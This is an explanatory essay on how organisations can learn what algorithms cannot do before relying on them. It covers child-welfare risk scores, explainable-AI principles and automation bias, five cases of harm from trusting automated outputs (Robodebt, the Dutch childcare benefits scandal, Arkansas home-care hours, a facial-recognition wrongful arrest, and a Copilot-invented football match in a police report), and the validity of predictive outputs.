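# Knowing what an algorithm cannot do before relying on it: explanation, testing and human trust

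## What an algorithm's limits are and who needs to know them

Public agencies, hospitals and banks use algorithms to score, sort and advise on cases that people once judged unaided. An algorithm can be right about most cases but unreliable for some, or it can be good at a slightly different task from the one its users have in mind. A limit is a kind of case, use or condition for which the algorithm's output does not justify the reliance people place on it. Work on finding limits comes from statistics, the psychology of people who supervise machines, and explainable AI, which develops methods for showing why a system produced a given result.

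In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child protection caseworkers meet to review reports of suspected abuse or neglect. They either assign each report for investigation or screen it out, which means taking no further action. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 such meetings, covering 207 reports. Each team read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed them. Teams that the county had picked at random then looked at a machine-generated risk score from 1 to 20. When one family's score was 12, a caseworker said, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means."

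The score ranks a child by the predicted chance of removal from home within 24 months. Children with scores under 9 had a chance below 5 percent, and children with a 20, the top score, had a chance of 35 percent, so about two in three of those with the top score would stay at home. The tool works from a pool of 460 predictors in child welfare and public benefits records. The score does not use the parents' criminal records or anything in the report that the team has just read.

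The county had covered part of this in a three-hour training. Even so, some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training material, and teams expected a parent's arrests to raise the score. The screen showed the removal percentage for each score, but the teams discussed only the score. Workers with a similar tool in another county did the same, according to *Better Together* (2025), an account of a field experiment.

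A caseworker looking at that 12 needs to know what event the number predicts, how often it happens to children with that score, and whether the number already reflects what the teacher or nurse on the phone has just described. The manager decides whether to use the tool at all, so he or she also needs to know whether removal is a sensible thing to predict, whether the scores hold up in this county, and what staff actually do with them. The developer, who builds the tool (in Douglas County, a university centre in Auckland working with the county), should know which families it scores badly and how it computes a score. The organisation that puts the tool to use is the deployer. Knowledge of what a system cannot do tends to get lost between developer and deployer, and the developer may not have it in the first place. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who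 study human performance, points out in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* that users generally did not build the system and so know less about what it cannot do.

More agencies will soon face these questions. In 2026 the US Administration for Children and Families awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive tools (StateScoop, *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*). Alex Adams, the official in charge, described the projects as "decision support, not decision making". Under that description, caseworkers are the safeguard, so they need to know when to disregard the score.

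### Three kinds of limit

The computation that turns facts about a family into a number is a model, and the number is its output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses "output" for any result or action of a system, so the word also covers a loan refusal, a list of recommended films, a driverless car's route or a chatbot's paragraph.

The simplest limit is an identifiable kind of case that the algorithm gets wrong, which average accuracy hides. The model in *Better Together* had a slightly higher AUC, a standard measure of how well a score ranks people, than the 0.72 of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An AUC of 0.72 means that if we randomly pick one child whom the authorities later removed and one whom they did not, the removed child has the higher score about 72% of the time. It doesn't show which kinds of children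 the tool ranks wrongly. Caseworkers in Douglas County suspected that the problem was with families who had no history on file. One of them, discussing a child hurt in an altercation with the mother, guessed that without the earlier entries the score "would be a 1". The caseworker was right about what goes into the score, but whether scores are too low for such children needs testing. Eiermann and colleagues studied the conversations, not the tool's accuracy.

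A score can also accurately predict something other than what its readers think it predicts. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a public web page of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS), describes the tool's score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The department's research summary, Allegheny County DHS (2024), states more precisely that the model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. Harm and removal overlap, but some children suffer harm that no court hears of, and a removal is itself a decision by officials. A model that predicted every removal would show what the agency and the courts were going to do, but it could still miss children who are harmed. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which an output measures what people take it to measure.

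Allegheny County had this problem with the first version of its screening tool, which combined two models. One predicted removal from the home, and the other predicted whether a child whose report the county had screened out would be reported again within two years. Screeners saw only the highest score in the household. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the methodology report for the second version, includes an example in which an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report, and a younger child scores 7 and 11. The screener sees only the 15, which predicts another report rather than removal. The department later dropped the repeat-report model because high scores could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect.

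An algorithm may also be used in conditions where nobody has tested it. The developers of the Douglas County tool trained it on records from the Denver metropolitan area, leaving out Douglas County itself. Conditions can also change over time. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of reports that Douglas County investigated fell by 8 to 10 percent, as the agency tried to correct for over-reporting of families of colour. Researchers call a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on a distribution shift. These differences do not prove that the tool failed in Douglas County, but a good result from Denver is not enough to show that it works there. The same applies to paper checklists. Allegheny County DHS objects that almost none of the manual risk tools used elsewhere have been validated locally.

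It is useful to distinguish these limits because they call for different evidence. A county can compare its scores with later removals in its own files to find groups of families that the model ranks badly, and to check whether the model works outside the place where it was developed. That comparison can't show that removal is the wrong outcome to measure, because it uses removal as the standard. Someone has to check that outcome against what the agency originally wanted to know.

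### Limits of the explanation

An explanation may have faults that the output does not share. Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Interpretable models, such as a short decision tree or a regression with a handful of weights, hardly need a separate explanation because a person can read them and follow their actual computation. For models that people cannot read, analysts use a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation. This can be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the result.

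The Douglas County tool doesn't fit neatly into this division, because a model that an analyst can read is still opaque to a user who has never had it explained. The tool is a regression, a standard example of a readable model, and its fitting method, the lasso, shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors towards zero, which leaves fewer of them to read. But the caseworkers had no training in any of this, so they guessed at the reasons for a score, in one case that it was high "probably because of the alcohol".

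Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, which is whether an explanation correctly describes how the model reached its output, from decision accuracy, which is whether the model is right about the case. Explanation accuracy is more commonly called faithfulness. An explanation can describe correctly and in detail how the model arrived at a wrong score, or misdescribe how it arrived at a right one, so a convincing explanation is not by itself evidence that the output should be believed. An explanation short enough for a caseworker with several reports still to discuss will also leave out detail that an engineer would need.

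### Relying too much, too little, and losing practice

Overreliance on an algorithm means following an incorrect output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, leads to overreliance. Appropriate reliance means following the correct outputs and rejecting the incorrect ones, which later experiments show is hard to bring about.

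The Douglas County transcripts contain little automation bias. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed a team's mind. Teams took scores that matched their own view as confirmation and explained away those that didn't. This looks like underreliance, though nobody can be sure without knowing how the children fared. Ignoring such scores may leave children worse off. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw a score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

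Call screeners in Allegheny County were right to be sceptical of an algorithm's scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a period when a fault in the system caused some of the displayed scores to be wrong. The screeners' decisions matched the scores that should have been displayed more closely than the scores they saw. Yet in interviews summarised by Allegheny County DHS, screeners did not know which data went into the score or how they were weighted. They did have the call and the family's records, which were apparently enough to make them doubt a strange score.

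An agency may not be able to count on such judgement indefinitely. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about chemical plants and cockpits. Bainbridge observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks. These include the hardest one, taking over when something has gone wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than ever, because skills decay without use and people learn how a process works only by working with it. Citing earlier studies of attention, Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The paper's last irony is that the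 most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Forty years later, *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reports the same pattern. It cites a study that counted 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Endsley adds that models that learn from data worsen the problem because it is hard to see what they base their results on, and that chatbots' fluency makes it even harder to judge how far to trust them.

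Caseworkers do not monitor instruments, and in Douglas County they decide every report themselves, so the vigilance problem applies to them only weakly. Loss of practice may be more relevant. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers' decisions follow the risk score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This does not prove that newcomers are less skilled, since they may just have less experience to weigh against the score. But as senior workers retire, fewer staff will have made these decisions before the tool arrived. Office routine also matters. Douglas County's teams stay in practice by reaching a view before they look at the score. In Allegheny County, the software makes investigation the default when a household with a child under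 16 scores 18 or more, and supervisors who disagree have to override it, which they do regularly.

### The knowledge-limits principle

In a document for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for explainable systems. The first three require that a system provide an explanation, that its audience can understand the explanation, and that the explanation be accurate. The fourth, "knowledge limits", requires that a system operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. This is an early official statement of the idea that a system should keep within its limits.

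One example is a program that identifies birds in photographs. If someone submits a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird too blurry to identify, the program should report that the image quality is too low. In both cases, it avoids giving a species name that the user might have believed.

The apple is an example of use outside the intended conditions, and the blurry bird is an example of a class of cases where errors are likely. Checking confidence doesn't help, though, when a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. The principle also does little to stop people from misunderstanding what an output means. A risk score could come from a complete file, in the right county, with high confidence, and its reader could still mistake a forecast of removal for a forecast of abuse, which no internal threshold would catch. HFES gives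 people more of the responsibility, recommending that users learn of every known limitation and that developers retrain users after each update. Both documents are advisory, and legal duties are separate.

### Knowing where a model errs and knowing how it works

Describing where a model errs is a smaller task than explaining everything it does. A county with a few years of its own referrals can compare scores with outcomes for each type of family and record where the scores are too high or too low. This gives a rough picture of the error boundary, the line between the cases a system handles well and those it handles badly. The analyst needs inputs, outputs and outcomes, but not access to the model's internals. A full explanation would have to account for every weight and every combination of inputs, including the great majority that cause no errors.

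The smaller task covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to separate out and that appear in the files often enough to count. A little knowledge of how the model works can help with other cases. For example, the Douglas County score uses no information from the new report, which is reason enough to distrust a low score after a first report of serious injury, even before any such child appears in the data.

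HFES similarly distinguishes explanations, which are usually retrospective and concern a system's general capabilities, from information about how reliable the system is in the current situation. It wants both, and for safety-critical uses it also wants tests with representative users in realistic conditions. Others would require less, but they disagree about what to leave out. According to Phillips and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin advises against using models that people cannot interpret for high-stakes decisions, unless one can prove that no interpretable model is as accurate. On the opposing view, a model that nobody can interpret is acceptable if the tests are good enough. A deployer therefore has to decide whether it must understand why a model produces its outputs before relying on them, or whether testing where they fail is enough.

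## Five cases of harm from trusting automated outputs

Courts, regulators and official inquiries have examined several cases in which an organisation relied on an automated output beyond its limits and harmed people as a result. The five described here come from Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The systems in Australia and Arkansas applied fixed rules. The Dutch benefits office and the police forces in North Dakota and Birmingham used machine learning, where software works out its own rules from examples.

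"The algorithm got it wrong" can describe different failures. Sometimes an organisation doesn't know about a limit because nobody has looked for it. Sometimes people in the organisation know about it, or have had warnings, and carry on. Sometimes the organisation acts unlawfully, and a more accurate output would not have helped. Most of the five cases involve more than one kind of failure.

### Robodebt

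Australians who receive social security benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments depend on what they report. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Department of Human Services compared those reports with income figures from the tax office, which covered longer periods. To make the two comparable, its software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights. If the result was higher than a person had reported, the department asked for an explanation. If the person did not supply enough information, the department raised a debt against them, which Australians came to call a Robodebt.

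The software divides a year's income equally among its 26 fortnights. For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and live on benefits for the second half. The software shows A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. In the 13 fortnights on benefits, the person earned nothing and correctly reported nothing, but now appears to have A$13,000 of undeclared income. If each dollar earned reduces the benefit by 50 cents (an invented rate, to keep the sums easy), the false debt is A$6,500. Averaging also understates income in the first half of the year, but that does not cancel the error, because the person claimed no benefit then. The calculation is correct for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

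The department treated a person's average income over a year as a record of what they had earned in a particular fortnight, which is a failure of construct validity. The debts could therefore be wrong even when the tax figures were accurate.

Seeing this took no technical skill. Justice Murphy, approving a first settlement in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), wrote that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits work casually or intermittently. A modest test would also have shown how large the errors were. The department worked out debts for roughly 202,000 members of the class action from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, and it could have run the averaging on the same people and compared the results.

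The department also had warnings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in many cases, and the government had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the scheme's data for a public inquiry, told ANU Reporter that he raised the problem in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that".

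The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* report concludes that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet submission for the scheme. It also concludes that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to prosecute anyone.

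That left recipients to catch the errors themselves. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, notes that the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed years-old payslips to disprove a calculation. Many could not produce them, or did not understand what the department wanted.

The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. In the 2026 judgment, Justice Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after such a death.

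Officials at first seemed unaware of a limit, but by 2026 it looked much more as if they had known of it and disregarded it. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to call it a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence, and the 2026 settlement includes a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

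In its 2021 declarations, the court stated the limit of averaging fairly exactly. A debt was invalid if the department relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate.

The government is paying A$475 million in compensation, on top of refunds and the A$112 million settlement of 2021. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the scheme expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. Reform is less complete. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has changed its budget process and how agencies answer the Ombudsman. According to The Standard's *Key findings of the robodebt inquiry*, the royal commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.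 In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions (Chaney, 2026, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 households in the Netherlands receive a childcare allowance, according to the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). During the 2010s the benefits office, then part of the tax authority, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of payments. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

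One of the office's tools, a risk classification model, used machine learning to score how likely a new or changed application was to contain errors. Staff then checked selected files by hand. A high score meant that a file resembled earlier files with errors. It did not show that this file had an error, let alone that a parent had cheated. If inspectors look hardest at certain families, they find more of those families' mistakes, and a model trained on the results will rate such families as risky.

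Until July 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Another input was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, the Dutch personal identification number. An adult with a recently issued number probably arrived in the country recently, so removing citizenship alone would have left some of the same information in the model.

The staff who checked the files had no way of noticing this. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government explained that staff received each selected case with only the service number attached, and that nobody told them why the model had selected it. As the government pointed out, this had the advantage of giving staff no basis for distinguishing between applicants by other characteristics. But the model had already distinguished between them, and reviewers who don't know why a case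 was selected can't object to the reason. When members of parliament wanted to see the model, the government replied that it could not turn it into readable documents at the push of a button.

The benefits office knew which inputs the model used, but outsiders took years to establish them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received a first tip about the processing of dual nationality in April 2017 and published its findings in July 2020, concluding that using nationality in the model was unlawful. Nextens reported that the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, blamed some of the delay on the tax authority, which had misled the regulator several times. The benefits office had already stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to work through a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

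It is uncertain how much of the families' suffering the model caused. It chose files for checking, and the ruinous demands came later in the process. Until 2019 officials, with the support of the courts, read the law as requiring parents to repay the entire allowance if they could not account for part of their childcare costs. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, without any score from the model. A perfectly accurate model would have sent families into the same process, so it would have reduced the harm only by selecting fewer of them. The Dutch state has treated compensation for the wrongful demands as separate from the question of whether to pay people for the use of the model, and an official study of the model's effects left that question open.

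### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services handed that decision to an algorithm. A nurse still went through a long questionnaire with the recipient, but software used the answers to place the person in a "resource utilization group", a category of people expected to need similar amounts of care. Each group had a set number of hours. The sorting rules did not adapt to new cases.

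Officials considered the result a fairer measure of need. A department spokesperson called the assessment "much more objective", according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. It was more consistent, since two people with the same answers got the same hours, but those hours could still be too few to live on. Recipients objected that the state had no evidence its nurses had been biased and no data on how many people had gained or lost hours. Officials maintained that a substantial percentage had gained hours.

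The people who sued had profound physical disabilities. They alleged that the change had cut their hours of help by an average of 43 percent, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That average covers only the plaintiffs, not everyone in the programme. A cut of that size would leave someone who had 40 hours of help a week with fewer than 23.

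The lawsuits forced the state's side to explain in court how the software calculated hours, which revealed mistakes that neither the nurses nor the recipients could have seen from the totals. The program did not handle cerebral palsy properly, and the software vendor had used a version that did not account for some problems caused by diabetes. Nobody in charge seems to have known this beforehand. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of people not knowing about a limit, and of an explanation of how the software worked revealing one. Testing could also have found the problem with cerebral palsy, if someone had entered two imaginary patients who were identical except that one had the condition, and checked whether their hours differed in a sensible way.

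Appeals did not expose the errors. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reported that a hearing officer overturned the cut to the hours of one recipient, Ledgerwood. That decision restored only Ledgerwood's care and did not change the software. Ledgerwood then joined six others in the state lawsuit.

They won largely on procedural grounds. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given adequate notice, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule on it. An algorithm without errors would have been just as unlawful if introduced the same way. A week later Griffen had to repeat the order, and told the department to explain why it was not in contempt of court (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018)). About 8,800 people were in the programme at that point. The obvious course was to let nurses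 decide again, as they had before the algorithm, but federal officials refused. They had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use the assessment tool, and they told Arkansas that it "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

Disputes over the programme continued for years. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a later lawsuit by three disabled people over reduced and terminated services and promised changes to prevent improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

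### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had surveillance footage of her but no name. Officers in neighbouring West Fargo used Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service. Facial recognition software uses machine learning to turn a face into a list of numbers, then searches a database for the faces with the most similar numbers. The search pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

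A search like this measures resemblance. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, the closest face belongs to someone else. A bigger database makes the problem worse in one respect, because the innocent person at the top of the list is likely to look more like the culprit.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, described the match in suitably modest terms, as "a potential suspect with similar features", PPC Land reported. A detective then wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. The detective's observation added very little to the evidence. The software had picked Lipps out because she looked like the woman in the footage, so a detective was likely to see the resemblance too.

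Evidence of where the Tennessee grandmother had been would not have depended on her appearance. Her bank records put her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. The Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, she told reporters (WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026)). She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive, Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reported. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December, and she left custody the next day, after 163 days. The dismissal was "without prejudice", The Jerusalem Post noted, so prosecutors may charge her again.

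Police forces had ample opportunity to learn about this limit. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition searches, and one of the people arrested, Robert Williams, had sued the Detroit police in 2021. For eight months after the Fargo arrest, the city's police chief, Zibolski, did not even know which system had produced the match. He thought it had come from a state database, and the department at first maintained that it had used the right safeguards. He then discovered that the match had come from the neighbouring force's software, and apologised at a press conference in March 2026 (MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026)).

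The department has since adopted a formal policy on facial recognition. Its interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that the original investigation "could have been more complete". According to Biometric Update, Lipps's lawyer said they were exploring state and federal claims.

### An invented football match in Birmingham

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that the council convenes to advise on event safety, followed police advice and decided that no visiting supporters should attend. The decision caused a national outcry. The panel met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration", this time with a written report from West Midlands Police.

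The match that report gives as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, never took place. The error is one of eight inaccuracies that Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, lists in a letter to the Home Secretary (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). Someone involved told Cooke that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

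Copilot uses a language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It can produce a fixture with a plausible opponent, competition and date whether or not the match was played. The force treated this text as an entry in a record. By 2025 it was common knowledge that language models generate false information, and anyone could have checked the fixture in a minute or two.

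The invented match did not cause the ban, because the panel had agreed to it eight days earlier. When the IOPC, the police complaints body, announced its investigation, it said the report of 24 October had underpinned the ban, but Cooke's chronology shows that the report can only have supported keeping it. However, on 10 October, before the panel's decision, the officer in command wrote to its chair about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that an AI search had supplied some of the letter's questionable information. Cooke believes that commanders had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. AI may therefore have contributed to the original decision, though nobody has established how much.

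People also played a large part. The invented match fitted a case that officers were already making. The police report gave the number of officers deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000, which the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which exaggerated the visiting supporters' part in the disorder.

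Several checks should have caught it. The force has an intelligence unit to validate such material, but some of the report never went through it, and senior officers approved the report anyway. The panel's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" placed on it, but the panel did little to check that it was. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the panel for not challenging the police account, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

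The people who used Copilot did so without authorisation and did not at first tell their superiors. As a result, Guildford gave members of parliament two wrong explanations for the fictitious match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping", and on 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected himself in writing six days later and retired that month. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may or may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

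The harm here is harder to measure than a debt or a night in jail. Supporters lost the chance to see their team, partly because of an exaggerated account of their conduct, and many Jewish people in Birmingham lost confidence in the police. Most of that would have happened without Copilot. But the case shows how a language model's false statement can pass through an organisation and reach a public body in an official report without anyone along the way knowing where it came from.

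### Patterns across the cases

People tended to treat outputs as more certain as they passed them on. In Australia an average was treated as a record of someone's earnings, and in Fargo a resemblance became the basis of an arrest warrant. The last people to receive an output often could not tell what it had originally been, so it is risky to rely on that knowledge existing elsewhere in the organisation or in a neighbouring police force.

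The human checks mostly failed because they relied on the same information as the output. The detective compared faces, as the software had, and the Birmingham panel read a police report to decide whether the police were right. The errors eventually came to light through other sources: payslips, bank statements, the Dutch police's own account of events, and testimony in court. Automation bias can weaken human checks further, but even a sceptical reviewer needs other information to check the output against.

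When an organisation presumes that its system is right, the people it affects have to prove otherwise, and they are usually badly placed to do so. Lipps was in jail, Robodebt's recipients needed old payslips, and people who ran British Post Office branches had to dispute shortfalls reported by the Horizon accounting software, which they could not inspect. A successful challenge may change nothing for the next person. Tribunal members in Australia and a hearing officer in Arkansas overturned individual decisions, but the systems behind those decisions kept running.

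Ignorance of a limit played a smaller part in these cases than one might expect, explaining only the coding errors in Arkansas. The other limits were common knowledge, or officials could have worked them out in an afternoon. This may partly reflect which cases become scandals. An inquiry is more likely when somebody ignored a warning, and a limit that nobody notices leaves no court record. A sepsis alert that hospitals used widely before outside researchers measured how many patients it missed may be a more typical example of an undiscovered limit.

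The distinction affects what would have helped. Better testing would have found the errors in Arkansas. It would have done less for Robodebt after 2017, when the government already had the tribunal's decisions and needed someone willing and able to stop the scheme. Explaining the model would not have been enough there either, because a division by 26 is already easy to understand. Writing down the intended use beforehand might have helped. If an official had been required to write that averaging gives the right fortnightly income only for people with steady pay, they would also have had to decide what to do about everyone else. In the Netherlands, the harshest demands followed from how officials read the law, and neither tests nor explanations of the risk score would have changed that.

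## Stating what an output will be relied on for

Before testing a system, a deployer has to decide what the output should establish. The simplest way is to write down the claim that a decision will rest on, the people and conditions the claim covers, and the action that follows. For Allegheny County's screening tool, the statement might read: "Judges here remove children with high scores from their homes more often than they remove other children reported to the hotline, so we will investigate reports about high-scoring children unless a supervisor objects." Readers can then see that the score forecasts a court-ordered removal and ask whether that forecast is a good enough reason to investigate.

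Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, want regulators to require a statement of what an AI output will be relied on for, with supporting evidence, wherever AI materially affects people's rights or opportunities. The legal part of their argument starts from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy. They argue that this right should cover what institutions infer from personal data as well as the data themselves. A job applicant may accept that an employer's record of past jobs is accurate but deny that it shows poor integrity, and a right to correct the record would not let them challenge that inference. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, had earlier turned validity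 theory into questions for organisations considering a predictive tool. Mukundan and colleagues also set out what should happen when the answers are unsatisfactory.

### From a forecast to a rejection

In their main example, an employer has a model that predicts whether a person will stay in a job for a year. Its predictions were accurate for past employees. Managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer proposes to reject low scorers automatically. The employer would then be relying on a forecast, a judgement of character and an assumption that rejecting these people will improve recruitment. Good evidence for one of these does not support the others.

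To support the forecast, the employer first has to define retention, including whether to treat resignations and dismissals alike. It also needs evidence about all applicants, but its records cover only the people it hired. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) points out that nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. One remedy is to score new applicants, hire some regardless of score, and track how long they stay.

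Judging workers' character requires a measure of diligence separate from how long they stay, because people also leave when conditions are poor or a better job comes up. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a test that 15 firms used to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. But output per hour, which the researchers had for about a quarter of the workers, was similar for all three colours. These figures don't support treating a red score as a sign of laziness. However, they cover only people who got the job, and managers may have hired the red applicants who impressed them in other ways.

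Deciding whether to reject low scorers depends on the effects of that policy. The 15 firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15 percent longer. Managers who overruled the test more often also hired workers who left sooner. These results support showing managers the scores, and perhaps giving managers less freedom to ignore them. They do not show what automatic rejection would do, because the firms did not require anyone to follow the test.

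### Construct, internal and external validity

Mukundan and colleagues sort the evidence under three headings. Construct validity, which the Robodebt averages lacked, is the match between an output and its supposed meaning. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied. Researchers usually reserve the term for claims about cause and effect, but here it covers other interpretations too. External validity concerns whether the finding still holds for the people, place, period and working routine involved when the organisation uses the system.

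The employer's use of retention as a measure of diligence lacks construct validity. The employer would have a problem with internal validity if it found that graduates of prestigious universities get better ratings and concluded that they work harder, because earlier advantages may have brought them both the degree and the best assignments. The forecast of their ratings might still be useful, since a prediction can work without identifying a cause. External validity would be in doubt if the firm began recruiting in another city, or raised its pay so that fewer people wanted to leave.

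A high accuracy figure can hide any of these problems. Developers often split one set of records at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. A quirk of the records then appears in both parts and helps the model pass the test.

### Why accuracy cannot settle what an output means

Suppose 1,000 workers had low scores and 600 of them left within the year, exactly as the model predicted. The 600 may have lacked diligence, or they may have been diligent people with long commutes. If the firm records neither diligence nor commuting time, it cannot tell which from its files, and another 10,000 files of the same kind would not help.

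Mukundan and colleagues put this formally. Let o stand for everything in a person's records and z for the hidden trait. The records have a distribution p(o), and a theory about the trait is a rule q(z | o) that gives the probability of each value of z for a person with records o. Together they imply a joint distribution:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

For any given o, the probabilities q(z | o) add up to 1, so summing over z gives back p(o) whichever theory one started with. Every such theory fits the records perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for any of them. Statisticians call such a trait non-identifiable. Causes raise the same difficulty, because many different causal models could have produced a given data set, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms*.

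Reading the model does not help either. A regression with five visible weights would show how the forecast depends on past jobs, but the weights only concern retention. Choosing between the theories requires different evidence, such as a work sample or an answer to a question about commuting, or an assumption that somebody can defend.

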